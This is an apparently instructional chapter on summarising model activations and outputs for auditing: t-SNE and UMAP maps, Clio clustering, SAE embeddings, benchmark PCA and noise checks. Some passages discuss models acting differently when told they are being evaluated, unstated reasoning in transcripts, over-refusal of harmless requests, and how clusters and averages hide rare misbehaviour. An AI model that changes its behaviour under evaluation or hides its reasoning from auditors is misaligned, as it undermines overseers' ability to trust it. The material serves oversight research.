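A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time. An auditor with thousands of activations, features or responses may first want to see how they group together, and can use t-SNE or UMAP to draw them as points on a map. The first two components of PCA also give a map, but PCA mainly keeps dissimilar points far apart, while t-SNE and UMAP mainly keep similar points close together.

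### How t-SNE places the points

The method comes from *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008). It starts by turning distances into probabilities. If point i had to pick one neighbour at random, with a preference for nearby points, the probability of picking point j would be

p(j|i) = exp(-‖xᵢ - xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(-‖xᵢ - xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except i, and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of point i extends. Suppose three other points lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from point i. If σᵢ is 1, their probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. If σᵢ is 2, they are 49%, 33% and 18%.

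The user sets σ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Perplexity equals 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. In the example, the perplexity is 1.7 when σ is 1 and 2.8 when σ is 2. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. For each point, the algorithm finds the σ that gives the chosen perplexity, so σ is small where points are crowded and large where they are sparse. It then combines the two probabilities for each pair into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points, so that all the pᵢⱼ add up to 1.

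Next, the algorithm scatters the points at random near the centre of an empty map and computes a probability for each pair there:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ - yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ - yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Here yᵢ is the position of point i on the map, and the sum covers all pairs. This curve falls much more slowly with distance than the bell curve in the first formula. t-SNE uses it because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat map only three can. Two points with 1% of the maximum similarity would be 2.1 units apart on the map with a bell curve, exp(-d²), but are 9.9 units apart with this one. The extra distance stops the points from crowding into the centre, but some of the empty space on a finished map therefore comes from the formula.

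Finally, the algorithm moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the map's probabilities match the original ones:

L = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss weights the two kinds of error differently. A pair with a probability of 0.10 in the original space but only 0.01 on the map adds 0.10 × ln(10), or about 0.23, to the loss. A pair with the reverse error contributes 0.01 × ln(0.1), or about -0.02.

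The total loss can never be negative, because the map's probabilities must add up to 1 and a pair that gets too much leaves too little for the others. If the other pairs share the difference in proportion, the total loss is about 0.14 for the separated neighbours and 0.07 for the distant points placed together. The gap is wider for larger errors, with totals of about 0.60 and 0.10 when the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.0001. t-SNE therefore prioritises keeping true neighbours together, even if some distant points end up side by side.

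The results can be very good at small scales. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits and then classified each image by its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.13% using positions on the map and 5.75% using all 784 original pixel values. The map also showed a small separate group of sevens written in the continental style, which the digit labels did not distinguish.

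### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph instead of probabilities. *An Analytical Survey on Recent Trends in High Dimensional Data Visualization* (2021) sets out the steps. The algorithm connects each point to its k nearest neighbours, and the connection from point i to point j has the weight

w = exp(-(dᵢⱼ - ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has weight 1. The algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the weights from each point add up to log₂ k. If the weights in the two directions are a and b, the combined weight is a + b - ab.

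UMAP then arranges the points so that the weights on the map, v, match the original weights, w. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which has two terms for each pair:

L = Σ [w ln(w/v) + (1 - w) ln((1 - w)/(1 - v))]

The second term penalises placing points close together on the map when they are far apart in the original space. A pair with a weight of 0.01 in the original space and 0.99 on the map adds about 4.5 to the loss, exactly as much as the reverse error. In theory, UMAP therefore lacks the imbalance in t-SNE. However, the software saves time by pushing each point away from only a random sample of the others, so the finished map does not minimise this formula exactly.

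UMAP's main settings are the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points on the map. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes UMAP as faster than t-SNE and better at preserving the overall arrangement of the data. However, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), who chose UMAP for *Embryology of a Language Model*, list its failure to preserve global structure among its common faults. An auditor should not rely on the large-scale layout of either kind of map.

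### Maps of language models

A map can show features as well as texts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) studied two versions of ALBERT, a small language model, that detect suicide risk in online posts. They fine-tuned one on real Reddit posts and the other on a mixture of real posts and synthetic ones that ChatGPT wrote to cover neglected topics. They trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features, used UMAP to map the features' directions, and labelled each feature with the topic on which it was most active on average.

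In the version trained only on real posts, the few features for immigration, perfectionism and family issues were scattered across the map. In the version trained on the mixture, there were more of these features, and they often formed compact groups. Ghanadian and colleagues describe the map's role as "primarily exploratory and qualitative", and they measured the separation of topics without it. They calculated the cosine distance (0 for identical directions) between the average feature values for posts on each topic and those for unrelated Reddit posts. The distance was larger in the version trained on the mixture for 11 of the 13 topics in their table. For relationship problems, it was 0.51, compared with 0.18 in the version trained only on real posts.

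This supports what the researchers saw on the map. However, the posts on each topic were synthetic and the unrelated posts were real, so a model trained partly on synthetic posts might separate them by style as well as topic. Real posts on each topic would make a better test.

Researchers can also use maps to compare parts of a model. Ning and colleagues used PCA to plot activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA layer by layer, and found a clear progression from early layers to late ones. They also used UMAP to map the outputs of attention components and MLPs (which process each token separately) in the middle layers. The two kinds of output occupied distinct regions. This separation also appeared with PCA and in every repeated run of UMAP, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

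Other details of these maps were less stable. In some runs for LLaMA, a few distant points squashed everything else into a small area. The researchers traced two groups of these outliers. One was a single full stop after the words "Russian Pancakes", and the other was mostly vertical bars from a different text. The two groups almost overlapped on the map, but their cosine similarity in the original space was only about 0.08. An auditor who relied on the map would have assumed that the model represented them similarly.

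*Embryology of a Language Model* is the best example of a map showing something a standard PCA plot missed. Wang, Baker and colleagues studied a model with only 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads (the separate units within its attention layers). Their table had 260,000 rows, one for each token in its context, and 16 columns, one for each head. Each entry, called a susceptibility, estimates whether that head supports or opposes the prediction of that token.

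The first principal component explained 95.2% of the variance, and the first three explained 98.4%. On the UMAP map, the points formed a long, thin shape that ran along the first component. The shape had a fin made up of spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces. The fin was not visible in a plot of the first three components, where its points lay inside a dense cluster. The researchers think the information that separates the fin is in the fourth or later components, which explain the remaining 1.6% of the variance.

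The fin seems to reflect something real about the model. The average susceptibilities of spacing tokens in the original 16 columns also changed with the number of spaces before them, and a fin appeared in three more models trained from different random starting points. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they do not know how. It is still unclear whether such maps would be as useful for a large model.

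### Searching for a withheld attribute

An auditor may want to know whether a summary reveals a sensitive attribute, such as age, that was left out of the data. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) compared several methods on this task in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, using tables of survey and census answers rather than activations. They took 22 questions about ethics from the World Values Survey for five countries and withheld the respondents' ages. They also withheld age, income and capital gains, along with the columns most correlated with each, from a US census dataset of 27,024 records.

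Bingham and colleagues' own method, SOMtime, uses a self-organising map, which is a grid of prototypes, or typical rows. For each row of data, the algorithm finds the closest prototype and moves that prototype and its neighbours on the grid towards the row. SOMtime then gives each row three coordinates, two for its position on the grid and one for its distance from the closest prototype. They tested whether this third coordinate rose or fell with the withheld attribute.

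For the other methods, the researchers first took the best correlation between the attribute and any single axis. This can understate how well t-SNE and UMAP capture the attribute, because rotating their maps doesn't change the distances, so the directions of the axes are arbitrary. If age increases along a diagonal with a correlation of 0.44, each axis may show a correlation of only 0.31. The researchers therefore added a rotation-invariant score, which uses regression to find the best combination of all the axes and tests it on rows not used in the fit.

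In the table, the first number is the single-axis score and the second is the rotation-invariant score. Both scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly.

| Withheld attribute | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP | Autoencoder | SOMtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Canada) | 0.22, 0.44 | 0.21, 0.27 | 0.31, 0.42 | 0.34, 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Age (US survey) | 0.23, 0.29 | 0.24, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.23 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.52 |
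| Age (census) | 0.11, 0.36 | 0.10, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.00 | 0.22, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Capital gains (census) | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.43 |

The new score doubled PCA's result for Canada and more than tripled it for age in the census, but SOMtime was still well ahead. Several other methods' scores fell, although the paper claims that none did. The largest fall was for capital gains, where the autoencoder (a neural network that compresses each row and rebuilds it) had almost matched SOMtime before its score dropped from 0.40 to zero. The paper doesn't explain this drop, and overfitting is an unlikely cause with 27,000 rows and so few axes.

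A deeper problem with the comparison is that SOMtime's third coordinate measures how badly the grid fits a row, while the other methods' scores use only positions. A fairer test would include a similar measure for them, such as the reconstruction error of PCA or the autoencoder.

The survey has only 22 questions, so PCA with 22 components loses no information. Its rotation-invariant score of 0.44 for Canada is therefore about the best that any weighted sum of the answers could achieve. SOMtime's 0.85 would have to come from nonlinear patterns, and it is high enough that somebody should replicate it before auditors rely on the method. The study does show that a t-SNE or UMAP map can hide an attribute present in the data, so an auditor who has labels for the attribute should also train a linear probe on the original table.

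### What a map cannot show

The size of a cluster is a poor guide to how varied its members are. If one group of responses is ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE makes σ ten times as large for that group, so the probabilities within the two groups are the same and the groups can look equally compact. UMAP also adjusts its scale at each point. The documentation for umap-learn, the standard UMAP software, lists evenly spread data among the method's assumptions.

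The distance between two clusters is just as hard to interpret. If σ is 1, a point 10 units away gets a weight of about 10⁻²² before normalisation, and a point 20 units away gets about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are effectively zero, so almost nothing in t-SNE's objective makes it place the second point further away than the first.

Even a wide gap on the map may correspond to a tiny difference in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, because the constant cancels out of the first formula. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within two groups and 4 between them, so that points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 turns these into 101 and 104. t-SNE draws the same map, although points in different groups are now only 1.5% further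 apart than points in the same group.

Bergam and colleagues prove that a perfectly clustered map can come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weak. They also prove that points that are almost equally far apart can produce any map t-SNE can draw. In one demonstration, they changed the distances among 200 equidistant points by about 1% and got very different maps. UMAP was also very unstable on these points.

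Clusters on a t-SNE map can still reflect real groups. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates groups that are round and far enough apart in the original space. Ignoring a constant added to every distance may even help, since random noise spread over thousands of columns adds roughly such a constant. But a reader cannot tell from the map alone whether t-SNE has removed noise or exaggerated a trivial difference.

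How a method treats outliers may matter most to an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour. t-SNE makes each point's probabilities add up to at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of points, so even an isolated point has to sit near something on the map. Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how isolated any point can look. They also compared t-SNE and PCA on financial records of 5,050 users, 50 of whom were committing fraud. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. An auditor who wants to find unusual responses should rank them by distance from their nearest neighbours in the original space rather than look for isolated points on a map.

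Adding a single point can also destroy real clusters. The same researchers drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups clearly. When they added one point at the overall average, the two clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, random points are further from one another than from the centre (about 63 units against 45 if each column has a standard deviation of 1), so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could change its clusters significantly. Adding an average activation to the table as a reference point before drawing the map is therefore risky.

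### Checking a map

The simplest check is to draw the map several times with different random starting points and settings. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledge that t-SNE can give a different map on each run, though they found that the quality varied little. Wang, Baker and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear on every map. Redrawing the map helps remove accidents of a single run, but t-SNE could still exaggerate the same weak difference every time.

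A neighbour preservation score measures how well the map keeps neighbouring points together. For each point, the auditor finds the ten nearest neighbours in the original space and counts how many are also among the ten nearest on the map. If six are, the score for that point is 0.6. A random map of 1,001 points would score about 0.01 on average. A good overall average can hide a cluster of points that were not neighbours in the original space, so it helps to compute the score for each cluster separately. The score cannot detect exaggerated gaps, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged.

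To test for exaggerated gaps, the auditor can map structureless data with the same settings. One way to make such data is to shuffle each column separately, which keeps each column's values but breaks the links between columns. A stricter control is to draw random points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance matrix as the real data, so that it has the same principal components but no separate groups. If the control map has islands like those on the real map, the islands on the real map are not evidence of clusters.

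Finally, the auditor should confirm any important cluster in the original space. One measure is the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster with its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. It runs from -1 to 1, and higher scores mean clearer separation. In the example with squared distances of 1 and 4, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance lowers the score to about 0.015, although the map stays the same.

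A low score does not prove that a cluster is false, because noise in thousands of columns can hide a real difference. A better test is to draw the map from half of the responses, pick out two clusters, and compute the difference between their average activations in the original space. The auditor then projects the held-out half onto that direction. If the clusters are distinct, the held-out responses should fall into two groups with few in between. If they form a single group, the gap on the map probably came from the method or from chance.

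## Summarising outputs when the internals are closed

An auditor with black-box access sees only the text a model writes and its test scores, not its activations. There is too much of both to read, so the auditor can sort transcripts into named groups, reduce a table of test scores to one or two numbers per model, or place models on a map according to how differently they answer the same questions.

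### Sorting transcripts with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. The k-means algorithm then sorts embeddings of these answers into clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

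The clusters depend on what the auditor asks about each conversation. Grouping by topic puts two conversations about tax together, while grouping by the user's prompting style might separate them. The auditor also has to choose the number of clusters, k, and k-means returns that many whether or not the data contain distinct groups. Tamkin and colleagues think conversations form a continuum rather than separate groups, so the share of conversations in any one cluster depends partly on where the algorithm draws the boundaries.

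To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right top-level category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the top-level categories are reliable, but not that the names of thousands of small clusters are, and artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones. An auditor should therefore check the names on the data being audited. One way is to give a judge model the cluster names and some of the original texts, then count how many texts it matches to their original cluster.

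Clio also has to protect users' privacy. The model that answers questions about each conversation and the model that names the clusters both leave out private details. Clio discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained after all these steps. Tamkin and colleagues could not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is difficult to provide for free text, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from systems of this kind.

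The minimum cluster size hides small groups, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to see. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it drops the minimum and the final privacy check, and only a few authorised staff can see the results. In one such run, Anthropic found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the conversations exposed a network of automated spam accounts, which Anthropic banned.

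Clusters can also reveal mistakes in other safety tools. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with how concerning Claude rated them. The two measures correlated at 0.71 across clusters, and the researchers examined the clusters where the measures disagreed. The classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't find problems that Claude and the classifiers both miss.

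Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI at work. In 2025 the evaluator Transluce released Docent, which does a similar job for transcripts of AI agents and lets users search for a behaviour by describing it in words.

An outside auditor rarely has a company's real conversations and may have to use a public collection, which has its own biases. Tamkin and colleagues found that one such collection, WildChat, contained many requests for image-generation prompts, while another, LMSYS-Chat-1M, had more conversations that tested a model's limits.

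### Sparse autoencoder features as embeddings

Ordinary embeddings tend to group texts by subject, which doesn't help an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features instead. These features come from a separate "reader" model, so the method also works on text from a closed model.

The researchers ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each of 65,536 features reached in the text. This gives one number per feature for each text, and most of the features have a label. An auditor interested in tone or reasoning can keep only the features with relevant labels and cluster the texts on those.

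Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of embedding on 1,000 answers to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the answers by content, such as time and distance, money, or counting objects. An embedding model that accepts instructions did much the same, even when told to group the answers by reasoning style.

The researchers then kept the 500 SAE features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". These features separated the answers into one group that ordered its steps with "first" and "then", another that used connectors such as "so" and "since", and a third that went straight to the calculation.

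The SAE clusters were not cleaner overall than the clusters from ordinary embeddings. Using only the cluster descriptions, a judge model assigned 55% to 75% of the answers to the correct SAE cluster. For ordinary embeddings, the figure was 94% for money and 98% for counting, but only 42% for time and distance. SAE features are therefore useful because they let the auditor choose what to compare, but the auditor still has to check how coherent each cluster is.

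The same features can show how one model's answers differ from another's. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared in answers to the same 1,000 prompts. They had a language model turn the largest differences into hypotheses and used a judge to check every response. Grok 4 pointed out ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than nine other frontier models. Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

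An auditor who has some of a model's training data can look for odd links between prompts and responses. In the data for Tülu 3, an open model, researchers found that maths prompts often went with the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested the model on new prompts and found that it had learned this pattern. It also used the phrase on some coding questions, when they had several parts and mentioned a character. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is built on the same base model, never used the phrase.

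However, this method has the usual weaknesses of SAEs, including feature absorption. The dictionary may also lack the features an auditor needs most. About 4,000 features had no label, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire, which made the SAE, had removed many of the harmful ones.

### Reducing a table of test scores

An auditor can run PCA on a table of test scores just as on activations. The first component usually gives every test a positive weight, so a model that does well on most tests scores high on it. Researchers often call this component general capability.

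Its size mostly reflects how strongly the tests correlate. If b tests all have the same correlation r with one another, and each column has a variance of 1, the first component explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (b - 1)r) / b

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning whose average correlation was 0.675. If every pair of tests had that correlation, the first component would explain 70% of the variance and would be the average of the standardised scores. For the paper's 26 chat models, it explained 70.8%. Calling this component general capability is an interpretation of why the tests correlate.

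Epoch AI describes two explanations for why scores on different tasks tend to rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds.

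In Epoch AI's own analysis, the first component explained about half the variance. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and maths scored high on it, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent view.

The choice of models also affects the first component. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. An auditor who wants to compare current models should therefore include only models of about the same age.

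Components can seem meaningful in a small table even when the scores are random. Ten models on twenty tests allow at most nine components after centring, so nine components always explain 100% of the variance. In a random table of this size, the first component alone explains about a quarter of the variance on average, more than twice an equal share. A first component that explains 25% of the variance in such a table is therefore not evidence of a real pattern.

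### Do safety tests measure safety?

If better models do better on almost every test, a high safety score may reflect general capability. Ren and colleagues tested this by computing the rank correlation between models' positions on the first component and their scores on various safety tests, where higher scores always meant safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
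|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Answers correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the text gives no answer | -0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | -0.50 |
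| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | -0.67 |

A developer could raise the scores at the top of the table by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Tests of what a model knows about ethics correlated strongly with capability, while tests of how it tends to behave did not. Capability also predicted the sycophancy score quite well, but the more capable models in this group were more sycophantic.

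These models date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent work has found similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. The rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label were often only weakly correlated. BBQ accuracy, supposedly a measure of bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. An auditor should therefore not accept it as evidence of fairness, even though it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

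Scores on benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more than scores on benchmarks for the same concept. A component that seems to represent safety could therefore partly represent skill at multiple-choice questions.

Safety may also have more than one dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. The third factor is less certain than the others because it rests mainly on two benchmarks that correlate moderately (0.58).

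One benchmark in the refusal group, OR-Bench-Hard, correlated negatively with the rest. It tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, so the negative correlation means that models that were better at refusing dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the benchmarks would hide this trade-off.

With few models, even a strong correlation may be due to chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents. They found a correlation of -0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour in others and avoiding harmful tasks when they used seven models, but 0.02 when they used 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The researchers also ran PCA but drew no conclusions from it, because no component could be distinguished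 from noise.

An auditor should check how each test computes its score before combining the scores. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in the same study, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models.

### Putting every model on one scale

PCA needs a complete table, but developers rarely run every model on every test. Epoch AI filled the gaps in its analysis with estimates from similar models, which may make the table look simpler than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this by fitting a formula only to the scores that exist:

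score = σ(α(C - D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the predicted score is about 79% for GPT-5, which has an estimated capability of 2.65, and about 39% for GPT-4o, which has an estimated capability of 1.77.

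Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula can therefore place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

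The differences between predicted and actual scores can be more useful to an auditor than the capability estimate. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. An unexpectedly high score may mean that a model is specialised, or that its developer trained it on material close to the test. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks.

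The researchers also tested whether the scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, so they recommend using it only to prompt further investigation.

Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, and publishes separate versions for maths and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have consistently scored higher on the software index than on the general index, while their weakness in maths may be shrinking. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic has included its own version of the index in its system cards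 since Claude Mythos Preview, with additional results from internal tests.

These numbers help an auditor compare models, but they barely measure honesty or fairness. Most of the tests cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and a single scale cannot show that one model is more capable but less honest than another. The numbers also depend on how people group the questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

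### Placing whole models as points

Test scores record only whether answers were right. A method called data kernel perspective space compares the answers themselves and represents each model as a point. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) outlines how it works. The auditor sends the same questions to every model, several times each because the answers vary, and measures how much each pair of models differs. One simple way is to embed the answers and average them for each question:

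dᵢⱼ² = (1/m) Σ ‖x̄ᵢ(q) - x̄ⱼ(q)‖²

Here m is the number of questions, x̄ᵢ(q) is model i's average embedding for question q, and the sum is over all questions. Multidimensional scaling then looks for a position for each model so that the positions reproduce these distances. If models A and B are 3 units apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart, the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) reproduce the distances exactly. With many models, a two-dimensional map can only approximate them.

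For this distance, classical multidimensional scaling gives the same positions as PCA on a table with one row per model. So ten models again allow at most nine dimensions, and the largest differences may have nothing to do with safety. If the models differ mainly in answer length, the map may show little besides length.

*Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) recounts that researchers have used the method to track language models as they interact and influence one another. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) proposes using a model's position to predict its mix of training data, its benchmark scores or its safety, but says these uses need more research. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the estimated positions approach the true ones as the auditor collects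 more data.

An auditor could also use the method to check whether a company has quietly changed a model, by sending the same questions each month and seeing whether the model's point moves. Sending them twice on the same day would show how much the point moves by chance.

Collecting enough answers can be expensive. Sampling 50 answers to each of 100 questions from 20 models produces 100,000 answers. Even then, averages can hide rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer to one of the questions 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that none of its 50 answers to that question is harmful. If one answer is harmful, it moves the average by only a fiftieth of the distance between a harmful answer and a normal one.

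### Rare behaviour, similarity and unstated reasoning

Clusters can hide rare behaviour in the same way. Suppose five transcripts in a cluster of 1,000 contain serious misbehaviour, and a language model names the cluster after reading 20 of them at random. The model has about a 10% chance of reading any of the five, and even then it would probably not mention the misbehaviour in a title meant to describe the whole cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

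Filtering before clustering helps. Ahead of the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics, then ran Clio on those alone. An auditor could similarly have a judge model flag suspicious transcripts and then cluster only those, although this finds only behaviour that the judge detects.

SAE features can help when the rare behaviour is an unusual combination of traits. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method found the pairings by counting which features occurred together. A language model that read the whole collection found the pairings inconsistently, depending on the order of the texts.

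The embedding model also determines which texts count as similar. When Jiang and colleagues searched for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while SAE features returned one that repeated itself. An auditor who clusters transcripts with ordinary embeddings could therefore group a model's lies with its honest discussions of lying. Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model would show which groups depend on the embedding model used.

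None of these methods can recover reasoning that a model does not write down. An auditor with only the transcript could have noticed Claude Mythos Preview's unused "No_macro_used=True" variable, but would have had to guess its purpose.

An auditor can still change the prompt and see whether the outputs change. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems, with and without a system prompt stating that it was being evaluated. Its answers showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often with the statement. Gemini therefore responds to being told about an evaluation, but the comparison can't show whether it recognises one without being told. A model that had already recognised the coding problems as a test might answer in the same way under both conditions.

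## Checking whether a summary can be trusted

PCA returns a first component even for random numbers, and k-means returns as many clusters as the auditor requests. The auditor therefore has to test a summary before using it as evidence. The table lists six checks in a suggested order. The early ones mostly reuse existing recordings, so they can rule out a bad summary before the auditor runs new experiments.

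| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare with noise | Random data would produce the same pattern |
| Repeat with other samples and seeds | The pattern depends on one sample or one training run |
| Predict held-out data | The pattern fits only the data the auditor searched |
| Compare with a simple baseline | A cruder method, or an untrained model, does just as well |
| Intervene on the model | The pattern accompanies the behaviour but does not affect it |
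| Try unfamiliar inputs | The pattern breaks down outside the data behind the summary |

### Comparison with noise

Suppose an auditor has 400 recordings of 4,096 numbers each, and the numbers are pure noise, all independent and with a true variance of 1. With unlimited data, every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would be 1 and no direction would stand out. With only 400 recordings, some directions vary more than others by chance, and PCA finds them. The Marchenko-Pastur law, a 1967 result that textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cover, predicts how far the eigenvalues spread. For n rows and p columns, the largest is close to

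(1 + √(p/n))² = (1 + √10.24)² = 4.2² = 17.64

The first component of this noise therefore seems to have about 17.6 times the true variance. The total variance is 4,096, so the component's share is 17.64/4,096, or about 0.43%. A slightly different formula in *A spectral theory for Wright’s inbreeding coefficients and related quantities* allows for centring and gives the same figure. With 40,000 recordings, the largest noise eigenvalue would be only 1.74.

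Noise can also hide a real direction. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) describes a threshold below which the first component is only noise, even though the data contain a real direction. To stand out, a real direction must have more than 4.2 times the variance of the others with 400 recordings, but only more than 1.32 times with 40,000.

Real activations easily exceed 0.43%, but this proves very little because the formula assumes independent columns with equal variances, and the columns of a real activation table have neither property. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes and improves a stricter comparison called parallel analysis. The auditor shuffles each column separately, as in the test for exaggerated gaps on a map, runs PCA on the result, and does this 19 times. The auditor keeps the first component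 of the real data only if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue from every shuffle. If the columns were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The auditor then compares the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues from the shuffles, and so on.

One very large component can make this test miss smaller ones, a problem Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Suppose a single component adds a variance of 1 to every column in the example. Shuffling turns that variance into noise, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue doubles to about 35. A second component with an eigenvalue of 25 would then fail the test, although it is well above the real noise level of 17.6. Subtracting the first component from the data before testing the second fixes this. Shadowing matters for activations because massive activations often produce one dominant component.

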